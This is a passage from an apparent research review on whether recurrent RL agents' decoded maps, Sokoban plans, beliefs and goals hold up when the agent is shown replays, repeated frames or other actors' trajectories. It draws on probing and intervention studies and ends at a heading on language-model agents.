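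The heading input might prevent some of these mistakes, because a real turn changes it by 10 degrees and a collision does not. Nobody has tested how much the network relies on each input. The clusters show that its memory distinguishes actions as well as collisions, so a wrong action could plausibly disturb the collision signal. The agent might then also remember walls in the wrong places.

### Maps and transplanted memories

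Wijmans and colleagues next trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, showing where the agent could walk within 2.5 m of its path. The decoded and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For comparison, a decoder trained on the memory of an untrained network taken along the same paths gave an overlap of 12.5%.

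Because both networks followed the same paths, the trained agent's higher overlap can't come from choosing more informative routes. But the untrained network also scored above zero, so some of the map can be decoded from the inputs and from regularities in how houses are laid out.

The same test was inconclusive for agents with a depth camera. The untrained network did slightly better than the trained one on the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network did better on a measure that gave equal weight to open and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). A sighted agent may have less need to remember details it can look at again.

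Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether another agent could use the memory. After the first agent reached its goal, they copied its memory into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and placed that agent at the original start. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

Only part of this improvement came from the transplanted memory. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored roughly 72%, about 13 points lower than those given the transplanted memory. Some of the improvement arose because Wijmans and colleagues excluded episodes in which the first agent had failed. The same exclusion would raise the first agent's own score to about 66%. The 13-point difference is therefore the better estimate of what the memory contributed. The memory was equally useful for the return journey,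 which suggests that it contained more than a list of moves.

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* reports a similar effect within one agent. When the researchers returned the agent to the start of a maze but left its hidden state unchanged, its later routes became shorter.

### What the navigator forgets

The navigator remembers some parts of its path better than others. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to estimate where the agent had been at earlier steps. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for decoders that received the memory from an unrelated episode. The errors were larger for places the agent had visited on a detour, a section of the path that roughly formed a loop. Of 216 episodes the researchers checked by hand, 62% contained at least one detour, and the average detour lasted 101 steps.

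A foreign trajectory with more detours than the agent would normally make could lower a probe's score for past positions, even if the agent's memory works as usual. A researcher could check for this by comparing the score with the probe's score on live episodes that contain similar detours.

An agent may also do poorly with a shortened memory for reasons other than missing information. Wijmans and colleagues note that rebuilding the memory from only the latest observations, as in their thousand-step test, puts the agent in situations unlike those in training. They therefore trained other agents with a fixed memory length from the start. These agents outperformed the original agent when it was limited to the same length, so missing information didn't fully explain the original agent's failures. The longest memory they could train was 256 steps, and agents trained this way still didn't match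 an agent with unlimited memory.

One experiment in the appendix does require dead reckoning. Wijmans and colleagues again transplanted a memory into a second agent, but trained and tested this agent with zeros in place of its position and heading, so it had to navigate using only the transplanted memory and its previous actions. It often succeeded when the goal was no more than 5 m away, although it had to allow for collisions, in which a forward action doesn't produce a full step. This agent had learned to work with zeros, so the result doesn't show that the original navigator would still work if a recording left out its position. The second agent's only self-motion signal is its previous action, so a replay without that action would contain no information about the agent's movements.

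## Does a plan form only while the agent takes its own steps?

Unlike a position estimate, which adds up past movements, a plan concerns future ones. An agent can't carry out its plan during a replay, but in one closely studied agent, the plan still improves when the agent receives the same picture repeatedly and none of its chosen actions take effect. The agent does need time to compute, a memory that carries the unfinished plan from one step to the next, and a picture that stays consistent with that plan. A live run normally supplies all three, so their effects are easy to mistake for an effect of acting.

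### Sokoban and the DRC network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and 8 by 8 squares of usable space. The player sees the whole board, and nothing on it moves randomly.

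In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this puzzle by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. They called the design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a grid, with a set of numbers for each square of the board. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times before every move. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

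If f stands for one pass through the three layers, the memory changes at each step as follows:

h(t) = f( f( f( h(t−1), o(t) ), o(t) ), o(t) )

The previous action does not appear in this formula. Guez and colleagues feed the memory only the encoded observation and its own earlier state, and they define the policy as a function of past observations. The agent's actions can therefore affect its memory only by changing what it observes. An exact replay needs the recorded boards and the right starting memory, but no recorded actions, so missing or shifted action inputs can't cause errors in this network.

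The formula also doesn't mark where one step ends and the next begins. If the same board arrives k times in a row, the network applies f a total of 3k times, just as it would if it were built to make 3k passes before each move. Five identical frames, for example, produce 15 passes.

### Reading the plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* probes a DRC(3,3) agent. For each square of the board, one probe predicts the direction of the agent's next step onto that square, and the other predicts the direction of its next box push off that square. Either probe can also predict "never". The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode.

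Each probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square being predicted. It has 160 weights, so it can do little to solve the puzzle by itself. Also giving the probe the numbers for the eight surrounding squares barely improved its predictions, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square. The predictions tend to form routes from boxes to targets when they are drawn as arrows on the board.

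The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would look accurate. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions and gives all five answers equal weight.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and fitted similar probes. On difficult levels, the probes had F1 scores of 86% for box pushes and 72% for the agent's own moves. The box-push probe could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

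Both groups also changed the plan stored in the memory to see whether the agent's behaviour would change to match. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning*, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required move at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of the levels that tested walking, and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of the levels that tested pushing. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

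Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, changing single moves on the most difficult standard levels. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent pushed it in the new direction in 49% of cases. Some of the failures involved directions that would have left a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Changes to the agent's own planned moves succeeded only 7% of the time, or 21% if success with any alternative direction counted.

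The two studies used different levels and changed the memory in different ways, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Both support the idea that planned box pushes affect what the agent does. The evidence for planned walking is more mixed, perhaps because most of a Sokoban solution lies in the pushes and the agent's walking largely follows from them. Researchers testing whether a plan survives a replay should therefore look at the pushes first.

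### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of the 2024 network and found that the plan can be read without a probe. The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid of numbers. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The other 37 mainly hold short-term information, such as the next action, or fixed features, such as target positions, and some have no clear meaning.

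When the network receives a board, it starts a plan by activating path channels beside the boxes, the agent and the targets. In the following passes, its recurrent weights extend these activations forwards from each box and backwards from each target until they meet. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.

The network can also abandon a route. Obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, and the weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it. This weakens the blocked stretch, and another route can take its place. In one example, a route grew backwards from a target, ran into a wall, and shrank back to an earlier junction, where a different branch grew and reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive in similar situations, the neighbouring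 part of the plan survived in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves and 49% in channels for imminent ones. If several routes for one box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

Researchers disagree about whether this process counts as search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* compares it to a search that runs from both ends at once and evaluates its routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigned values to several plans and chose the best, although they had low confidence in this result. Later work on path channels describes local competition between routes, which could explain why a probe for the value of each plan failed. In all three accounts, the plan develops over several passes.

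None of the growth described so far requires the agent to move. Movement matters once the plan is under way. After a push, the next board shows the box and the agent in new positions, and the network's response to them cancels the completed move. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the later push in a channel for distant moves, then transfers it to a channel for imminent moves once the first push is over. This handover depends on a change in the picture, so it can't happen while one frame repeats, but a recording of the first push should trigger it just as well, whoever made the push.

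To test whether the plan relies on memory, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the carried-over values of selected channels and recomputed them from a single observation. This removed what the network had built up over earlier steps but kept whatever it could work out from that observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

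This experiment measured solved levels, not how well a probe could decode the plan, but it is the best evidence that earlier steps contribute to the plan in this network. It doesn't show whether those steps help because they give the network extra passes, because the agent moves during them, or both. Separating the two requires an experiment in which the passes continue while the agent stays still.

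### A better plan from the same picture

A thinking step is a time step in which the agent receives the same observation again and its chosen action is not carried out. This makes it an open-loop test with an unchanging stimulus.

Guez and colleagues introduced the method by forcing trained agents to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which had been selected because a smaller DRC, trained with its memory reset at every step, failed to solve them in ten attempts. An ordinary LSTM, whose memory has no grid, did not improve with the extra steps, so not all recurrent networks benefit.

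In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers gave their agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 passes. The probes' F1 scores rose for both the agent's moves and the box pushes. The agent hadn't moved yet, so its movement can't have caused the improvement.

The rising score alone doesn't prove that the plan got better, because the score measures how well the probe's answers match what the agent did after all 15 passes. If the agent's plan changes from one good route to another on the tenth pass, the earlier plan counts as wrong even though it would also have solved the level. The additional levels the agent solved are better evidence that its plan improved.

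Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the decoded plan became longer as well as more accurate, and that six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, an agent without it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which fairly often blocked the rest of the solution. Thinking steps therefore seem to help by letting the plan cover later boxes before the agent makes a push it can't undo.

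Repeating a frame has limits. The solve rate fell slightly with more than 16 thinking steps, and some long routes stayed out of reach however many steps the agent had. In a test with zigzag corridors, the network solved boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 upwards. The later study found that the plan's activity fades as a route gets longer, and extra passes can't complete a plan whose activity dies out along the way. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights by 1.2, the network could solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares. Replay doesn't cause this kind of failure, because it also occurs when the agent acts.

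### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent often takes a few steps early in a level and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They found 13,702 such cycles on their medium-difficulty levels, and most of the cycles began within the first five steps. Pacing looks wasteful because the agent receives a small penalty for every step, but it might also look like evidence that the agent has to walk to plan.

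Their explanation is that pacing gives the network more passes before an irreversible push. At the start of a cycle, the probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them, while the plan grew by 2.0 squares per step during cycles and 1.4 outside them. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a poor plan has more room to improve than a good one, whether or not the agent is pacing.

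Three other experiments avoid this problem by replacing the walking with waiting:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Six thinking steps before the agent may move | About 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappear |
| Thinking steps in place of each cycle, for the same number of steps | In at least 60% of levels, the agent then follows the same path as before for 30 steps or more |
| Training with a "do nothing" action that costs less than moving | The agent waits more often, while the total number of steps spent waiting or pacing stays roughly the same |

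The second result is the most informative for replay because it compares the agent's own steps with a repeated picture. Thirty steps is the median length of a solution in the ordinary training levels, so an agent that matches for that long has often followed the same solution to the end. In most levels, the network evidently needed neither the walking nor the slightly different pictures it produced.

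In up to 40% of levels, the paths separated sooner. This could mean that walking contributes something that waiting does not, or that the two histories left slightly different values in memory, which tipped the choice between equally good routes. The study compared the agent's paths, not its decoded plans, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Probing the same agent after N steps of pacing and after N thinking steps would be a more direct test.

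The agents in the training experiment also differed in the share of levels they solved, from about 60% to 70%, so the lower penalty for waiting may have affected more than how they spent their spare time. The experiment still supports the idea that agents with no waiting action pace mostly as a way to wait.

### Planning on a board without a player

Even during a thinking step, the agent is on the board and about to move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also tests boards with the agent removed. No action could have an effect on these boards, and no boards like them appeared in training. The probes still decoded routes connecting the boxes to the targets, and these routes developed over the first six steps.

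The researchers present these cases as examples and don't report how often they occur. They also mention that the network sometimes formed a plan on an empty board and lost it many steps later, for reasons they couldn't explain. Together with the slight fall in performance after 16 thinking steps, this suggests that a researcher can repeat a frame for too long. A probe applied only at the end of a long presentation might miss a plan that had formed earlier.

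In another set of examples, a wall appeared in the middle of an episode and blocked an obvious route. The network dropped that route from its plan and built a different one. The agent's earlier actions had neither caused the wall nor made it predictable, so the network can revise a plan in response to events unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

A plan doesn't strictly require memory either. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* and Taufeeque et al. both report evidence of plans in a ResNet, a network without recurrence that processes each board from scratch. Replay can't weaken a plan in such a network, but the network also can't carry a half-finished plan to the next step.

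### What other recordings would probably do

The evidence so far covers live runs, repeated frames and boards without a player. The mechanism also allows predictions about other kinds of recording. The entries in the last column of this table are inferences, except those for the exact replay and the repeated frame, which were measured.

| What the network receives | Passes on each board | What its memory contains when the board arrives | Likely effect on the decoded plan |
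|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Three | The same as in the live run | None, because the activations are identical |
| One frame, repeated | As many as the researcher allows | The plan so far for this board | Improves at first (measured) but may eventually fade |
| Isolated frames, with a memory reset before each | Three | Nothing | Short routes remain clear, long routes are incomplete |
| Shuffled frames from one level | Three | A plan for the same walls and targets, with boxes elsewhere | Patchy, and worst for boxes that have moved |
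| Shuffled frames from different levels | Three | Remains of plans for other boards | Weak, possibly worse than after a reset |
| Foreign trajectory | Three, but successive boards differ little | A plan that mostly still applies | Largely intact, unless the recorded player moves too soon or departs from the plan |

Showing the agent isolated frames could leave long plans unfinished. Suppose a box is 12 squares from its target and the plan grows by one square per pass from each end. These numbers are invented, and the real network marks several squares at once. A single frame allows three passes, so the plan covers six of the 12 squares. If the researcher resets the memory before every frame, the plan never gets past six. If the same frame appears twice without a reset, the two ends meet on the sixth pass. A route of four squares is complete in either case. The loss should therefore be greatest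 for long routes, and a low average score could hide complete plans for short ones.

An isolated frame is less of a problem in Sokoban than in a task where the agent has to remember something it can no longer see. In the corridor with the goal cue, if the recording leaves out the cue, the agent can't recover it however long it stays at the junction. A Sokoban board shows everything the agent needs, and a board from the middle of a level looks much like the start of an easier level. Repeating the frame should therefore recover most of what the reset removed.

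The small DRC that Guez and colleagues trained with constant resets solved about 95% of the easy levels using one frame at a time, but it had learned under those conditions. The network in the path-channel study could not solve any level when its hidden state was replaced with its average value at the first pass of every step. That is a harsher change than a reset to zero, and it may have disrupted more than the memory of earlier steps. Even so, a network trained with memory may not work normally without it.

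A repeated frame may also lead to a different plan from the one the agent had at that moment in the live run. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by writing parts of a plan into the network's starting memory. Their level had two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. The network normally settles on the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. When the starting memory contained both routes, each two squares short of completion, the network settled on the longer one. It settled on the shorter one when the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter route lacked two.

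The board was the same each time, so the contents of the agent's memory determined which route it took. A replay that starts from an empty memory could produce a plan for the other route. A probe scored against the live agent's behaviour would then do badly, even though the replayed agent had formed a complete plan.

Shuffled frames should cause more trouble, because they leave the network with a wrong memory rather than an empty one. If the frames come from different levels, the network has three passes to clear routes that now run through walls and to begin new ones. The examples with an added wall suggest that it can do this for a single change over several steps, but nothing suggests that it can do it for a whole board at every step. If the frames come from a single level but are shown out of order, the walls and targets stay in place. The plan for a box that hasn't moved might then survive,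 while the plan for a box that jumps back and forth would have to be rebuilt each time.

A foreign trajectory avoids this, because every board follows from the last by a legal move. The network has no action input to contradict the picture, and it removes completed pushes from the plan based on the new board. If the recorded player pushes a box along the planned route, the plan should shorten as usual. If the player pushes it somewhere else, the network has to revise that part of the plan, much as it does when a wall appears. The planned walking should be less stable than the planned pushes, because it depends on where the agent stands, and the recorded player may keep walking in other directions.

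Timing could matter as much as the route. A live agent tends to pace while its plan is still poor, which gives it extra passes before it pushes a box. A recorded player's moves don't depend on the network's plan. If the live agent would have paced for four steps but the recorded player pushes a box at once, the network has 12 fewer passes before the first push. If the recorded player takes longer to push than the live agent would have, the plan may be better developed than in the live run. A researcher could mistake either difference for an effect of agency, when the cause is the number of passes on a nearly unchanged board.

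Some recordings also contain mistakes that the agent wouldn't make. Once the recorded player has pushed a box into a corner, there may be no complete solution left to plan. A weak decoded plan after that point isn't evidence that replay weakened it, because the network would face the same unsolvable board if it had made the mistake itself.

### Games that don't wait

Sokoban is unusually well suited to repeated frames. The whole board is visible, and only the player can change it, so it stays the same while the player thinks. Plans may depend more on live interaction in games that lack one of these features.

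One such game is Mini PacMan, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze as it collects food. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports preliminary probe evidence that a DRC agent also plans in this game. This extends the planning result beyond Sokoban, but it doesn't show whether the plan would improve on a repeated frame.

Thinking steps may not extend the network's plan here as they do in Sokoban. In the version of the game that Guez and colleagues used, each ghost moves with a probability of 95% at every step. If these chances are independent, a given ghost stays still for five steps in a row about three times in ten million. Five thinking steps with the ghosts frozen would therefore show the network something that almost certainly never occurred in its training, which could put its memory in an unfamiliar state. Letting the ghosts move while the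 player waits would be more natural, but the plan would have to keep up with a changing board, and the ghosts might catch the player.

Replaying another player's trajectory would be less of a problem in Mini PacMan than this might suggest. The ghosts would chase the recorded player, who is visible in the same picture, so the recording would remain consistent. The effect of the pills that let the player eat ghosts is also visible, because the ghosts change colour as it wears off. The network could no longer influence where the ghosts go, but it would still have the information it needs to plan around them.

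The agent's own steps probably matter most when it can't see its surroundings all at once. Repeating an observation would give the blind navigator of Wijmans and colleagues more computing time but no new information about where the walls are. The agents in the maze with the pink wall are an intermediate case, because they see only part of their surroundings. Copying another agent's route may have weakened their representations even though their network, like the DRC, has no action input, so the missing action input is probably not the only reason the Sokoban plan holds up so well. The fully visible board is a more likely reason, although nobody appears to have tested this by hiding part of a Sokoban board and comparing thinking steps with live ones.

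## What happens to beliefs and goals when the actions are not the agent's own?

The Sokoban agent can plan from one picture because the picture shows the whole board. When part of the surroundings is hidden, an agent has to act on probabilities that depend partly on its own actions. If it is shown a recording of somebody else, the replay may supply an action that nobody took, or the network may make a wrong inference from an action that somebody did take. A replay preserves a goal if it includes that goal in the input, but a goal that the agent chooses during the episode may differ from the recorded actor's or never form.

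### How an action changes a belief

A belief state is the probability of each possible situation, given all past observations and actions. Let b(s) be the probability of situation s. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns situation s into s′, O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in s′, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The action appears only in T, which shifts the probabilities toward the situations the action would have led to. The observation is then used to correct these probabilities.

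Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms that look identical, and its belief in the left room is 0.9. It chooses "switch", which takes it to the other room with probability 0.9 and otherwise has no effect. It can end up in the left room because it was there and the switch failed (0.9 × 0.1), or because it was in the right room and the switch worked (0.1 × 0.9). The new belief is the sum, 0.18. If the replay supplies "stay", which never moves the agent, the belief remains 0.9. The belief now favours the wrong room even though every observation is correct.

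Informative observations can gradually fix this. Suppose the agent then stays in place for three steps, the replay supplies those actions correctly, and a sensor with 80% accuracy indicates the right room at each step.

| Belief in the left room | Replay supplied "switch" | Replay supplied "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| After the switch | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| After one reading | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| After two readings | 0.01 | 0.36 |
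| After three readings | 0.003 | 0.12 |

A probe that only decodes which room is more likely would be wrong after the first reading and right from the second reading onward. But the odds of the left room stay 41 times too high in the faulty replay, because each reading divides them by four in both columns.

Repeated omissions also make the belief too confident. If the recorded agent switches at every step, the correct belief goes from 0.18 to 0.76 to 0.30 and approaches 0.5, because each switch might fail. A replay that always supplies "stay" keeps the agent's belief at 0.9.

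The belief of 0.9 is still correct given the inputs the network received, so a probe that decodes it would be marked wrong only if scored against the actual room.

A network without an action input has a different problem because it must estimate its last action from its own policy. If it would have chosen "switch" and "stay" equally often, its best belief is the average of 0.18 and 0.9, or 0.54. That is reasonable in a live run. But if the recording comes from an agent that always stays, the correct belief is 0.9, so the network's belief is too low even though its inputs are complete.

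### Do trained networks keep track of beliefs?

The formula describes an ideal observer, and a trained network may compute something else. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five types of recurrent agent to estimate the future reward of each action. The networks received the previous action and the current observation, and nothing in the training referred to beliefs. The researchers then calculated the belief at each step from the known rules of the environment and measured the mutual information between that belief and the network's hidden state.

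Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One version of the T-shaped maze had 51 positions and two possible goal sides, or 102 situations. If all of them are equally likely, a hidden state that identifies the situation exactly provides log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. To estimate the actual mutual information, Lambrechts and colleagues trained another network to distinguish real pairs of hidden states and beliefs from shuffled pairs. The better the network does this, the higher the estimate. The method can also detect information that a linear probe would miss.

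The best agents in this maze reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information. It also generally rose during training in a longer maze, in a maze where some moves go in a random direction, and in two hiking tasks where the agent senses only a noisy altitude. Agents with more information about the belief tended to earn more reward, with linear correlations between 0.53 and 0.82. Both quantities rise with training, so the correlations don't show that one causes the other.

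Measuring total encoded information in bits can hide the loss of a goal. In the maze, which side the goal is on accounts for only one bit, and the agent's position accounts for the other 5.67. A network that no longer encoded the goal but still encoded the agent's position exactly would reach 85% of the maximum.

To see whether the relation held for other policies, Lambrechts and colleagues replaced the agent's choices with random actions at a probability ε, which they varied from 0 to 1. They did this only for the GRU. Mutual information still rose with training at every value of ε, but was lower when the policy was noisier.

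When ε is 1, the network's preferences have no effect on the episode, so by the induction argument its hidden states are the same as in a complete replay of a random walker's episodes. This is probably the closest published test of whether beliefs survive on a trajectory the agent did not choose, and the result is fairly reassuring. The experiment did not test missing or incorrect actions, though, because the network always received the actions that were actually taken. The estimator was also trained on the same noisy episodes it measured, so it could find the information even if its format had changed. A probe trained on live runs might do worse.

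The lower figures for noisy policies don't necessarily mean weaker encodings. A walker that never left the first ten cells of the maze could be in only 20 situations, so even a perfect belief would provide at most 4.3 bits. The random policy in the mazes stepped forward half the time, so it made progress, but the range of situations could still have differed.

Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that the result generalised because estimating the value of every action requires more information than picking the best one, and because the agents took random actions 20% of the time during training and so learned from varied histories. An agent trained with little exploration might generalise less well to episodes in which it did not choose the actions.

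The harder hiking task illustrates how a wrong action could mislead an agent. The agent faces one of four directions and never observes which, so it must infer this from how its altitude changes as it moves. If the recorded agent steps backward and its altitude rises, the way up is behind it. If the replay supplies "forward" instead, the same altitude readings suggest that the way up is ahead, and the estimated direction is off by 180 degrees. The true direction never changes during an episode, so the error would last until later movements provided enough evidence against it. Lambrechts and colleagues didn't test this.

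In tests, information about variables that have no effect on reward generally decreased during training. If a probe can't decode such a variable during replay, the network may have discarded it in live runs too.

### When an action is evidence about the world

Even a correctly recorded action can mislead a network, because what the action reveals depends on what whoever chose it knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so anyone who sees the expert choose box 1 can conclude that the prize is there. An agent that chooses box 1 by guessing learns nothing about where the prize is until the box opens.

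Let θ be the hidden location of the prize, a the action and o the observation that follows. If the action is evidence, then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

If the action is the agent's own choice, then

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that θ did not influence the choice. The formulas differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were at θ.

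A model trained to predict experts' recorded actions learns to treat each action as evidence of what the expert knows. When the model then acts for itself, it treats its own guesses as if an expert had made them. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and demonstrate it with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

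Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is better than any particular alternative by three. But the model also counts its own choice as evidence, which multiplies the same odds by six. Each failure therefore doubles the odds in favour of machine 3, so the model can keep picking it even when it is a poor choice. In one published run, the model picked machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although another machine was the best. Two of the three runs that counted the model's choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine, while all three runs that treated past actions as the model's own choices ended on the best one. Six runs are too few to show how common the error is.

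An agent trained by reinforcement learning should normally learn the belief update above, which omits P(a | θ). Its actions depend only on its own history and on chance. Once that history is known, the action gives no further information about the hidden situation, so the term cancels.

When the recording shows an informed expert, the predicted effect of replay depends on how the agent was trained. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would probably ignore what the expert's choice reveals, so its belief about the prize's location would stay at 0.5 until the box opened. The agent wouldn't know the location at that point in a live run either, though a researcher might mistakenly conclude that replay had caused the encoding to be lost. For a model trained to imitate experts, the recording resembles its training data, so replay may overstate how accurate the model's belief is when it acts.

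If the recorded actor was guessing, the imitation model would become confident for no good reason. It generally can't distinguish a guess from an informed choice, because an action input contains the action but not the reason for it. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating observed and chosen actions as entirely different symbols. The brain is thought to do something related by sending the sensory system a copy of each motor command, called an efference copy, so that it doesn't mistake the agent's own actions for outside events.

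These errors can occur only when a hidden variable influenced the recorded choices and the observations don't fully reveal it. If the agent can see what is in the boxes, both formulas give the same answer, and if the observations give only partial information about the contents, the difference is usually small. Replaying another actor's trajectory is riskiest when that actor had a map or cue that is missing from the recording, or knew less than the experts in the training data.

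The training method matters too. Ortega and colleagues describe one in which the agent chooses its own actions, and at each step it is shown the action an expert would have taken. The agent learns from the expert's action, but its own action stays in its history, so it learns to imitate the expert without treating its own past actions as evidence.

Reinforcement learning may not protect an agent completely. Suppose a corridor agent tends to turn towards the goal's side. Its previous action then indicates where the goal is, and the network could use that action as a reminder instead of keeping the cue in its hidden state. Replaying a recording of a walker that turns the other way might replace the agent's goal with the opposite one. Random exploration should discourage this reliance, because it makes the previous action a less accurate reminder. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents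 use their previous actions this way.

### Which goals survive a replay

Agents can acquire a goal in several ways, and each requires different things from a recording. The last column of this table is inferred from how the agents work.

| Source of the goal | Example | What the replay needs | Likely effect of a foreign trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input at every step | The blind navigator's target position | The recorded goal input | The recorded goal remains available |
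| A cue at the start | The corridor | The cue, or a hidden state saved after it | The agent adopts the recorded actor's goal |
| Discovery during the run | A maze whose exit the agent has to find | The whole search, or a hidden state saved after it | The agent may learn where the recorded actor found the exit |
| A choice among several options | A forager choosing where to eat | The agent's own history | The agent may choose a different goal |

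A goal supplied at every step is the easiest to preserve, but decoding it shows little about what the agent does with it. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) varied the information maze agents received about their target. Even an exactly optimal representation of the goal did not reliably improve control. A probe could therefore decode the goal perfectly from an agent that navigates poorly.

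Changing a goal input during a replay can also change the agent's beliefs. Ortega and colleagues point out that a model trained on recorded behaviour may treat a requested outcome as evidence. For example, suppose that a bridge over a river was intact in half of the recorded episodes, and that experts reached the far side in 90% of the episodes when it was intact and 10% when it was broken. If a researcher sets "far side" as the goal, the model's belief that the bridge is intact rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the request is not evidence about the bridge.

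Goals the agent discovers are harder to preserve because they depend on a long history. For example, Li and colleagues' agents carry what they have learned about a maze from one attempt to the next. Similar behaviours also produced similarly shaped hidden-state cycles, so the hidden state contains information about how solutions relate to each other.

A recording of another agent's search might not be a good substitute for the agent's own search. The observations would show where the exit is, but without an action input, the network may misjudge how the recorded agent got there.

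### A forager that chooses where to go

Simmons-Edler and colleagues study foraging agents in an environment called ForageWorld, where no input specifies a destination. An agent sees the 9 by 11 grid of cells around it and its own health, food, water and energy. It earns the most reward by keeping all four above half their maximum. After exploring a new arena, it starts returning directly to places where it has found food.

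Simmons-Edler and colleagues inferred the agents' goals from this behaviour. They looked at the agent's situation 50 steps before each meal and asked what distinguished the patch it was about to revisit from other patches it knew. Across 7,978 observations from five agents, the strongest predictors were how recently the agent had visited a patch and how many cows (the agents' food) it had seen there. Agents also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. These patterns suggest the agents' choices depend on memory, but the statistical model left much of the choice unexplained.

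A separate analysis of the hidden state decoded the agent's past and future positions, but not which patch it had chosen. The researchers also didn't test whether editing the hidden state would change the agent's destination, whereas *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* did a similar test with plans in Sokoban.

A decoder that predicts the agent's position 50 steps ahead might be using an encoded destination or, more simply, the agent's current position, which also helps predict its future one. For example, an agent at the eastern edge of the arena can only stay at that edge or move west. A decoder might therefore beat the study's baseline, which used the average distance agents move, even if the network encoded only current position. The study doesn't report how much of the decoder's success depends on an encoded destination.

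If the agent is shown a trajectory recorded from another forager, the part of the score that comes from the agent's current position should mostly survive, because any forager has to turn back at the edge. The part that comes from the agent's own destination would count as an error whenever the recorded forager went somewhere else.

An exact replay would preserve both parts, but it would require the agent's 9 by 11 view at every step, which the study doesn't list among its logged variables. It wouldn't require the actions, because the network has no action input.

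The lack of an action input could matter in a foreign trajectory. The network can detect a step from how its view shifts, whoever took the step. But in an open area where every cell looks alike, it may have to rely on the move it would have made itself, like the network that arrived at 0.54 in the two-room example. Decoding of past positions would then probably degrade most in such areas.

The agent would also receive the recorded forager's food and water levels, and could form a goal that suits that degree of hunger. Suppose its goal is to reach a patch in the north, but the recorded forager walks south. In a live run, the agent would reach the patch, eat, and no longer need the goal. In the replay, it never reaches the patch. The goal might persist for longer than it ever does in a live run, or the network might drop it as the patch gets further away. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report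 no replay test, so it is unknown which would happen.

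## Does the problem arise in language-model agents that reread a transcript?

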